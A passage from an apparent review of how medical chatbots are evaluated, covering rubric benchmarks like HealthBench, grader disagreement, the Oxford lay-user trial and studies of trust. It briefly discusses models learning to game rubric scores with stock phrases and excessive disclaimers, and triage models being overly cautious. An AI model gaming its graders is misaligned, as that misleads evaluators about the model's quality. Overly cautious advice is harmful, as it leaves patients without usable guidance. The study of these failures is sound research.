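The material the model was given probably matters as well. Srinivasan and colleagues gave ChatGPT a web address and a one-line request for a total out of 80. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak pasted in a full transcript with the video's title, channel and upload date, so the model had some of the provenance details. Blackman et al. found that adding guidance on DISCERN and asking about each question separately helped only modestly.

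A correlation also does not detect some kinds of error. Suppose doctors give three pages 30, 50 and 70 points, and a model gives them 45, 50 and 55. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model has rated the poor page fair and the excellent page only good. Blackman et al. measured the size of the differences as well as the correlations, which is a tougher test.

Finally, ChatGPT scored each video only once, so we don't know how consistent its scores were. A range of 17.5 points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 5.7 points for a single run, and the videos' scores had standard deviations of about 5 to 7. With that much noise, the correlation with even a perfect human rater would be only about 0.7. So either ChatGPT-5 was much more consistent on these transcripts than the other models were on web pages, or the 0.90 was partly luck. Scoring each video ten times would have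 shown which, and would have taken only some extra computing time.

Averaging the scores from ten runs removes random variation but leaves any consistent bias, and Blackman et al. found that it brought the models no closer to the human scores. The human scores are also a limited standard, because matching them exactly would not require a model to mark down the page with ten spoonfuls.

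## Do rubrics written for AI answers avoid the old faults?

The old checklists didn't catch the ten spoonfuls of paracetamol because none of them has a question about the dose, but a rubric can include one. Its author usually writes it for a single conversation, knows what a good answer would contain, and can deduct points for a dangerous mistake.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their eight-week-old baby has a temperature of 39°C. A doctor writes four criteria for the reply and gives each one points according to its importance. A grader, human or model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A reply meets a criterion with negative points if it makes the mistake the criterion describes.

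| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby seen urgently | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Lists the signs that mean calling an ambulance | +6 | No | 0 |
| Uses everyday language | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Gives an unsafe dose of paracetamol | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| Total | 20 available | | 6 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, so this reply gets 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. A total below zero counts as 0%. HealthBench and *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which uses cases from online medical communities, both use this formula.

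Without the last criterion, the same reply would score 14 out of 20, or 70%. The score reflects the overdose only because the doctor thought of that error in advance.

Very different replies can also get the same score. A reply that listed the ambulance signs and met no other criterion would score 30% too. It would contain no overdose, but it would also contain no advice to have the baby seen.

### What is in HealthBench

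According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The criteria fall into five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. None of these is about provenance, so HealthBench has no equivalent of the JAMA benchmarks.

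*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews. The median overview was graded on 12 criteria. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria, each for a single conversation, and the rest came from 34 "consensus criteria" that many conversations share. About 30% described content that an answer should avoid. DISCERN has no such criteria. A rater can mark a leaflet down for leaving out a drug's risks, but no question lets them penalise a dangerous instruction.

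Rubrics also suit conversations better than the web checklists do. The grader sees what the user wrote, so they can pass a reassuring reply about a playful four-year-old but fail the same reply about an eight-week-old. Some HealthBench criteria reward a model for seeking missing information, which no web page could do.

### Where physicians disagree

HealthBench physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Differences in how hard the criteria were to meet explained another 15.8%, and neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8%.

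Judging by how often pairs of physicians disagreed, a little over 70% of that 81.8% comes from physicians marking the same answer differently. The rest comes from real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion that others miss.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for factors that predicted the disagreement but mostly failed to find any. Medical specialty and answer length hardly mattered. Disagreement was highest on criteria about seeking context (30.0%), followed by criteria about emergency referrals (25.8%), where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

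Missing information was one of the few things that clearly affected how often physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no clear effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Adding details such as the baby's age could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but it would make a benchmark less like real use, because real users leave such details out.

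No physician marked the same answer twice, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement reflects settled differences of opinion. Some of it may arise because the same physician would mark an answer differently on another occasion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

These figures cover only the 34 consensus criteria. Agreement on the criteria written for individual conversations, which make up most of each rubric, could be higher or lower.

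#### What this does to an overall score

If the 22.5% applied to a whole rubric of 12 criteria, a second physician would change two or three of the marks, and even one changed mark can greatly affect a single answer's score. Suppose the reply about the baby said "see a doctor soon", and a second physician decided that this was not urgent enough. The reply would lose its 10 points, its total would drop to −4, and its score would fall from 30% to 0%.

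A model's average over thousands of conversations is much steadier because random differences between graders mostly cancel out, but consistent differences remain. If one grader always assumes that a parent would have said if their baby was very young, and another never assumes this, their averages will differ however many conversations they mark.

An average score can also hide rare failures. A model that scores 60% on every conversation has the same average as one that scores 64% on 15 of every 16 conversations and 0% on the other. This difference matters to patients, so a benchmark should report both a model's average score and how often it makes dangerous mistakes.

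### Can a model do the marking?

Paying physicians to mark tens of thousands of criteria for every new model would be expensive, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to mark each criterion separately. Researchers usually check such graders with macro-F1, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two sets of marks match exactly. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by marking every criterion as met.

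In *ClinConsensus*, a newer benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), Chinese physicians prepared 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. In LiveMedBench, another newer benchmark, a small language model writes the criteria from replies that verified doctors had posted online. Two physicians checked the criteria for a sample of 50 LiveMedBench cases and approved more than 90% of them.

| Benchmark | Physicians with each other | Model grader with physicians |
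|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.71 (GPT-4.1) |
| ClinConsensus | 0.77 | 0.76 (GPT-5.1) |
| LiveMedBench | 0.89 | 0.76 (GPT-4.1) |

On the first two benchmarks, the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable result, but physician agreement isn't a very high standard when physicians disagree so often. On LiveMedBench, the two physicians agreed much better, and the model agreed with them less well than they agreed with each other. The physicians may have agreed more there because many of the criteria are specific facts, such as whether the answer names norovirus as the likely cause.

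Good overall agreement can also hide a consistent bias. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians grading the same answers marked 51% and 54% as met. Choosing a different grader could therefore change a company's score by about 15 points. Rankings changed less than scores. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with a small model trained on physicians' marks, four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

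Even with these faults, a rubric seems to work better than asking for one overall grade. Yan and colleagues had a model grade answers both ways. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores when it used the rubrics and at 0.26 when it gave an overall grade. But even the higher correlation leaves about 70% of the variation in the physicians' scores unexplained, which is too much for judging single answers.

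Yes-or-no criteria may also suit human raters better than five-point scales like DISCERN's. An abstract reproduced by OpenTrain reports that raters of health answers agreed with each other more, and took about half as long, when they used precise yes-or-no criteria instead of rating scales.

#### Agreement with the wrong people

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether clearer criteria would reduce disagreement among five model graders from three companies (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026). They found the criteria on which the models disagreed most, had one of the five (Claude Opus 5.5) rewrite them, and ran the grading again.

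On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised the models' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may have settled an ambiguity in a way that all the models could follow but the experts had not intended. This is again the gap between reliability and validity, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a medical rubric works.

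The result may not carry over to medicine. On HealthBench, the rewriting had no detectable effect on either kind of agreement, but Han and Kim changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the marks.

Tests of the graders also revealed an odd failure. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an invented answer that consisted entirely of questions. It correctly explained that the answer should fail, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Failing an answer for not meeting a "no questions" criterion involves a double negative. Double negatives confuse people too, and a rubric's author can usually avoid them.

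The grader's instructions also affect how well its verdicts match those of physicians. In an exploratory comparison, the five models' majority verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.62 against the physicians' verdicts under HealthBench's official grading instructions, and 0.68 when the models simply gave a verdict.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric's author can list only some of the ways an answer might go wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests how much this matters by having models insert false statements into answers and comparing the scores of the original and altered versions. If no criterion covers the false statement, both versions can easily get the same score.

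HealthBench questions with longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but when the two scores differed, the original version was somewhat less likely to score higher on these questions. Adding criteria to a short rubric made it better at telling the versions apart, but the improvement levelled off as the rubric grew. So longer rubrics alone won't solve the problem. A separate check of each factual claim in the answer would be slower, but it wouldn't depend on anyone having predicted the error.

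The criteria can be faulty too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model to look for badly designed criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria for bundling several demands together. For example, a criterion might require a reply to tell the parent to go to hospital, explain why and list what to bring. A reply that recommended hospital but left out the list would earn no points, the same as one that did none of the three. The model also flagged 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. These rates vary a lot depending on which model does the checking, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

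#### Completeness again

A high DISCERN score was better evidence that a page covered its topic than that it contained no errors. Some rubrics for AI answers have the same weakness. ClinConsensus grades each case on 30 equally weighted criteria with no negative points, so an answer that includes a lethal dose might lose only one point in 30. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

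Physicians also answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. The 11 AI models in the study met between 40% and 52%, even though GPT-5.1, the stricter grader, marked their answers.

This does not show that the models gave better medical advice. A doctor answering a colleague or a patient picks out a few important points and leaves out much of what a panel could list. Zheng and colleagues treat 10 criteria as a benchmark for coverage and warn against reading it as a safety threshold. The team had also removed cases on which three earlier models scored above 50%, so the remaining cases were unusually hard for models.

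### Tying the criteria to evidence

Most rubrics are based on what their authors believe a good answer should contain. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to the medical evidence or explaining why one point matters more than another. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a standard system for rating how certain medical evidence is.

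Gumus used systematic reviews, much as Wyatt recommended for web pages in 1997. EvidenceAgentBench has 65 questions about treatments, which Gumus took from 50 reviews that the Cochrane organisation published between July and October 2026. The main criteria and penalties are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the direction of the treatment's effect | +3 |
| Gives the size of the effect, with its margin of error | +2 |
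| Rates the certainty of the evidence within one level of the review | +2 |
| Cites at least two relevant sources that it retrieved | +2 |
| Uses wording that matches the certainty | +1 |
| Reports the harms | +1 |
| Cites an invented source, or one it never retrieved | −6 |
| Cites an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overstates the evidence | −3 |
| Recommends a treatment for a specific patient | −3 |

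Gumus tested four models that could search the medical literature. When they were allowed to find the Cochrane review, their average scores were between 84% and 90%. They seldom got the direction of the effect wrong, but between 19% and 33% of answers lost the point for wording. Most of these answers were too confident, for example stating that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was weak enough to require "may". An answer would get full marks on DISCERN question 8 for any clear reference to uncertainty, even if it overstated or understated that uncertainty.

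In Gumus's design, software checks for invented citations by comparing the answer with a log of what the answering model retrieved, because the model grader had missed some invented citations and flagged some real ones in a pilot. Gumus also sent the grader empty answers to see whether it would find anything in them. It marked the empty answer as a refusal for 14 of the first 30 questions, so Gumus reworded the penalty for refusals.

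Evidence can supply the right answer, but someone still has to choose the points and interpret the criteria. When the review was available, a second model grader agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. They disagreed mainly over what counts as an irrelevant source. In a set of 169 answers, most from a harder test with the review hidden, the first grader penalized 1% for irrelevant sources and the second penalized 43%. Changing the grader altered the ranking of the models, and leaving out this penalty largely restored it. No physician has yet checked the rubrics or the marks, though Gumus has such a check under way.

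This approach also works only for some questions. A systematic review can show whether paracetamol relieves a child's discomfort, but it will rarely settle how urgently a particular baby needs to be seen or what a chatbot should ask first. Guidelines cover more of these decisions, but they differ between countries and go out of date, so the rubrics need regular updates.

### Training a model on the marking scheme

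A web publisher could satisfy the JAMA benchmarks by adding a name and a date, but an AI company can go much further and train a model to produce whatever the rubric rewards.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses HealthBench criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general principles, such as not making up facts. For each question, a model selects the relevant principles. The model being trained writes several replies, a grader marks them against those principles, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

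This raised scores on the original HealthBench criteria nearly as much as training on the physicians' own rubrics did. Putting the relevant principles in the prompt also raised the scores of models without this training, including GPT-5. Choosing the right principles mattered, since GPT-5 scored 60% with the relevant ones and 49% with all 29.

Training a model to meet good criteria improves its answers, much as the HONcode led publishers to add missing disclosures, so a higher score after training isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. Scores also rose on a Chinese benchmark with different criteria, which suggests the models learned something more general than how to pass HealthBench.

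A model may learn to raise its score in ways that don't help patients. Yang and colleagues mention stock phrases and excessive disclaimers as possible examples. They found that replies did not get longer, but they didn't test for either of these. Their training also gave every principle equal weight, so a serious safety failure counted no more than a minor one.

In ClinConsensus, models met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 39% of those about the details of a case. Models may have learned to collect easy points from the general criteria, or those criteria may just be easier to meet. Of the answers that met at least 10 criteria, only about 1% met none that were specific to the case.

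A model may also have seen the test questions during its original training. LiveMedBench adds new cases every week to reduce this risk. Of the 38 models Yan and colleagues tested, 32 scored lower on cases posted after the model's training data ended, although the largest drop was only about four percentage points. Changes in medical knowledge may explain some of the drop. Benchmark developers can limit both problems by keeping some questions and criteria secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the criteria make sense.

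### Too many scales and too few raters

Gagliardi and Jadad found 98 instruments for rating health websites, and hardly any had been tested. The best-known AI rubrics have been tested far more, but smaller studies are repeating the old pattern. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review by Yang, Ko and Woo, covered 71 studies in which people rated medical answers from language models. In 23 of them, the researchers relied on scoring criteria they had made up themselves, and only two studies relied solely on a validated instrument such as DISCERN.

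The studies also used the same words to mean different things. "Usefulness" could mean that an answer was relevant, complete or clear. At least 47 of the studies had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Only 12 studies had raters judge whether an answer could cause harm.

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found similar problems. Only 29% reported that raters did not know whether a person or a model had written each answer, and 56% gave no information on this. A doctor who knows an answer came from a chatbot may well mark it more harshly or more generously.

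Tam and colleagues responded with a framework called QUEST, which divides 17 qualities into five groups:

- Quality of information: accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, and usefulness.
- Understanding and reasoning: whether the model has interpreted the question correctly and reasoned logically.
- Expression style and persona: clarity and empathy.
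- Safety and harm: bias, potential harm, awareness of its own limits, and fabrication or plagiarism.
- Trust and confidence: whether raters trust the answer and are satisfied with it.

QUEST also divides a study into three phases: planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review. Its list of qualities includes consistency across repeated questions, which didn't need testing on web pages. But Tam and colleagues built the list from what earlier studies had measured, so including a quality doesn't show that anyone can measure it well. Trust and satisfaction are especially doubtful signs of quality, because people can trust and be satisfied with an answer that is fluent but wrong.

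Shared definitions would still make studies easier to compare. But researchers using QUEST have to choose their own questions and scales, so two studies can both follow it and produce scores that don't mean the same thing.

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, sets out what researchers should disclose when they publish a study of chatbots' health advice. To interpret a score, a reader needs details such as the model's version, the exact prompts and the date, especially once the company has replaced the model. Reporting standards have much the same strengths and limits as provenance criteria. Gumus, who follows CHART, discloses that the EvidenceAgentBench rubrics are one author's drafts. Readers can allow for that, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the rubrics are right.

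## Do people decide better with AI medical answers?

A rubric score describes a chatbot's reply, but what happens to a sick baby depends on what the parent does after reading it. The parent may have left out the baby's age, misread the advice or ignored it. To find out whether chatbots improve such decisions, researchers have to give chatbots to some ordinary people and compare their choices with those of others who look things up in the usual way.

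### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Nature Medicine published the trial in February 2026, but it ran from August to October 2024, so the models it used are now old.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best disposition, meaning what the patient should do next. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a disposition and named the conditions they had in mind.

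The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the NHS website. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

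| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

(The control group's percentages are from a news report, heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*)

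People with a chatbot were clearly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at deciding what to do. The decision matters more, because someone with gallstones can get to a doctor without knowing the word. But with 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points, in either direction, in what people decided.

Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The headline accuracy figure doesn't show this because it treats all wrong answers alike, whether someone called an ambulance instead of going to A&E or stayed in bed.

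### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people given the brain bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started. Even without that detail, the second reply was bad advice, because the three symptoms together can mean meningitis.

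The models made other mistakes that had little to do with the user. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many participants left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. So participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

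For GPT-4o, the losses before and after the model's suggestion were about equal. The model scored 94.7% when given the full scenario but 65.7% in conversation, a loss of 29 points. Participants' answers scored at least 31 points lower than the model did in conversation.

Participants were acting as patients, which could have affected the results in either direction. Real patients know where it hurts without rereading a scenario, but they have no written summary to copy from and may be too frightened to describe the problem clearly.

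In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, written for the charity Patient Safety Learning, Flashman (2026) responds to the trial by arguing that the public should be taught how to use chatbots. Training would probably help people who send one vague line. It would do less for the person with the headache, who needed the chatbot to ask whether it had started suddenly because they had no way of knowing that this detail mattered.

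### What newer systems can do

AI systems now do extremely well at diagnosis itself. In October 2026, Science published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents as a step towards medical superintelligence. In MAI-DxO, several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses and decide what questions to ask and what tests to order, taking cost into account.

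The main test used 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO got 83% right, while generalist physicians got 36% with textbooks and web searches and 22% without references, according to *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. On a set of emergency department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The study did not test specialists or whole teams, who would handle the hardest cases in practice. Even so, this is a very large lead over the kind of doctor most people see first.

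Another study in Science, from April 2026, used real cases from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding on their care. In one case, it correctly identified lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of a patient's symptoms based on their records.

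These results don't conflict with the Oxford trial. The model that suspected lupus worked from medical records written by clinicians. MAI-DxO had to ask for information, which is harder and more realistic than answering exam questions, but the simulation reliably supplied the findings. A parent at home can't order a blood test, and may answer "is she drowsy?" wrongly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

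*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a tidy written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which often settles the diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors read the referral letter and took a history, and their diagnosis at that point matched the final one in 66 cases. A benchmark built from finished cases doesn't test most of this work.

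Incomplete descriptions can greatly lower a model's score. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which researchers gave an older version of ChatGPT the kind of partial information people type when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both rated only 31% of its 94 answers as correct.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Published trials of lay people using the latest models are hard to find, so it is unclear how much results have improved since 2024. But the Oxford figures show that better medical knowledge could hardly have raised the share of people who named a relevant condition, because the models alone already identified one about 95% of the time. If GPT-4o had scored 100% alone and the same proportion of answers had been lost when people used it, the best result for users would have risen from 34.5% to about 36%. A model that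 asked better questions or stated its main conclusion more prominently could have made a much bigger difference.

There was more room for improvement on disposition, where even the models alone were right only 56% of the time on average. Models have also improved more slowly on disposition than on diagnosis. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 cases, where they had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reported a larger set of 9,900 assessments, in which the best model was right 74% of the time and models had improved only slightly since GPT-4.

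The models in the first of these studies seem to have been too cautious, because taking the least urgent of a model's repeated answers raised its accuracy by four points. The Oxford participants instead underestimated urgency, so a cautious model doesn't ensure that its users will seek care urgently enough.

The most encouraging evidence on real patients comes from a Google chatbot that took medical histories from 98 people at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians watching every chat never had to stop one for any of the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This suggests a newer system can handle the questioning that went wrong in Oxford. But the study had no comparison group, and 98 chats are too few to rule out rare dangers. It also didn't test what patients would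 have decided on their own.

#### Simulated patients

Most tests of newer models use another model as the patient, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. Bean and colleagues checked this method by repeating their trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants did much better than the real ones, with 60.7% naming a relevant condition and 57.3% choosing the right disposition. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated participants chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

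The simulation also didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Its disposition scores were only weakly related to those of real participants, and its scores for naming conditions were not related at all. Exam questions were no better at predicting difficulty. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on licensing exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

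This is a reason to be cautious about more recent work. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether models give in to a patient's mistaken beliefs. Its models include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which people get free in the two most popular chat assistants, but a third model plays every patient. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes a six-part scorecard for triage tools. In that study, GPT-5.2 runs one of the tools, plays the patient and acts as the automatic judge. A model may well interpret descriptions of symptoms unusually easily when it wrote them itself. Human raters also scored 40 of the cases, which is a useful check on the judge but not on the simulated patient.

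A test's format can also make a model look worse. After researchers found faults in ChatGPT Health's triage advice, OpenAI objected that people normally answer follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a related argument in its title. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to high scores on complete written cases. Advisory Board also quoted John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, as saying that a product like this needs a rigorous controlled trial before release.

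### Can people recognise a bad answer?

Users could protect themselves from a chatbot's mistakes if they trusted its good answers more than its bad ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in NEJM AI) tested this in three experiments with 300 people. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the researchers sorted them into high and low accuracy.

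In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second experiment, people imagined they were the patient and rated answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Rated valid | Trust, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
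| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, probably in part because the doctors wrote badly. Their replies were short and hurried, with spelling mistakes and unexplained jargon, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers. The comparison therefore depends as much on how doctors write on HealthTap as on the AI answers.

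The "low accuracy" category was also loose, since it included answers that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate. The physicians apparently knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have influenced their ratings. In a later comparison by the same researchers, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while a different group who didn't know found no significant difference.

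In the study, people's trust was only 0.2 points out of 5 lower for answers that physicians mostly doubted than for answers that physicians mostly approved of, but this doesn't show that people will accept dangerous advice from a chatbot. The answers averaged only about 40 words, and GPT-3 wrote poorly by today's standards. Current models make fewer mistakes but write better, so their mistakes are unlikely to be easier to spot.

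### A nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT

In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient got health advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). They told each person that the advice came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

People rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 when it came from the AI nurse and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT. The difference was smaller when they rated whether the patient should follow the advice, with scores of 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22 out of 4. Describing the AI as a medical specialist made no significant difference to either rating. This is mildly reassuring, because any company can describe its chatbot as a medical specialist.

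People's credibility ratings depended at least as much on whether the advice matched common sense as on who gave it. Some people read advice they would expect, such as going to the emergency department with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate for the case but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. People rated the surprising advice 0.48 points less credible in the chest pain scenario and 0.20 points less credible in one about diet, whichever source they thought it came from.

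It is sensible to doubt a chatbot that advises against going to hospital with chest pain. But people who judge answers by what they already believe could also dismiss a correct warning about a symptom they consider harmless, and accept a wrong answer that confirms their beliefs. All the advice in these two scenarios was accurate, so the experiment can't show whether labels help people reject errors.

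People who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as somewhat more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), but these people may be the least likely to check the AI's advice with a doctor.

The researchers also removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so everyone left in the experiment had noticed the label. Many people might miss it on a real screen, just as the readers in Heidelberg ignored disclosure statements.

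### Citations, confidence and disclaimers

Experts don't reliably catch errors even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers didn't warn them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. These physicians had relevant training and a limited number of source passages to read. Lay people with a row of links have neither advantage, so citations will probably protect them less.

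*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Only 19.4% of the chatbot users had cross-checked the information, and 48.4% had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than among people who used search engines, health websites or forums. The percentages are rough because so few respondents used chatbots, and people may not remember accurately what they checked.

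Two participants in the Oxford trial seem to have been swayed by the chatbot's manner, one explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A displayed percentage might be more useful than a confident tone, but only if it is accurate. Showing "90% sure" on answers that are right 60% of the time makes matters worse.

None of these experiments randomly assigned users to see a disclaimer, so they can't show whether users notice one or act on it. A good test would include both right and wrong answers, because a warning that makes people equally wary of everything can do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people advice that is right 90% of the time, and a disclaimer reduces the share who follow the advice by ten percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. The disclaimer would stop ten people from following bad advice and 90 from following good advice.

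In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, when people believed that a doctor had written the AI answers, they trusted the accurate ones more but not the inaccurate ones. This is closer to the selective effect a label should have, but the doctor label was false, and the source labels otherwise made little difference.

### Measuring the decision

Users' decisions need to be tested separately from a model's score because either can improve without the other. A company could raise its model's rubric score by adding ten correct points to a reply, but a parent might then miss the one sentence telling them to go to hospital. A shorter reply could be easier to act on but score lower.

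Users' opinions are a poor substitute for testing their decisions. The Oxford participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had made no better decisions. Many studies ask for users' opinions without testing their decisions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated chatbot answers for trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on them, but only physicians judged accuracy and potential harm.

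Intentions are closer to what matters. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two versions of Infermedica's triage tool by asking whether users' plans matched the recommended care. Some of the researchers work for Infermedica. This comparison would show whether users took in the advice, but not whether the advice was right. People also don't always do what they plan. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that experiments on following chatbot advice had mostly measured intentions, not behavior.

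The most practical main outcome is what care, if any, a person chooses to seek, compared with what doctors with all the facts would recommend. The comparison group should use their normal sources, as in the Oxford study, because the alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine rather than a doctor.

Trials should also report decisions that were too relaxed separately from those that were too cautious. Suppose 1,000 parents ask about a child's fever, and 50 of the children need urgent care. If every parent keeps the child at home, 95% of the decisions are right, but all 50 children who need urgent care go without it. If a chatbot gets 48 of those children seen but also sends 150 others to hospital unnecessarily, only about 85% of the decisions are right. Most people would prefer the second result, though a hospital might reasonably object to the extra 150 visits.

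Ideally, a trial would also follow people for some weeks to see who got worse. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm and a chatbot halved that risk, the trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most universities couldn't run a trial that large, but more people than that ask ChatGPT health questions every few minutes.

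## Who checks medical chatbots today, and what could an inspector check?

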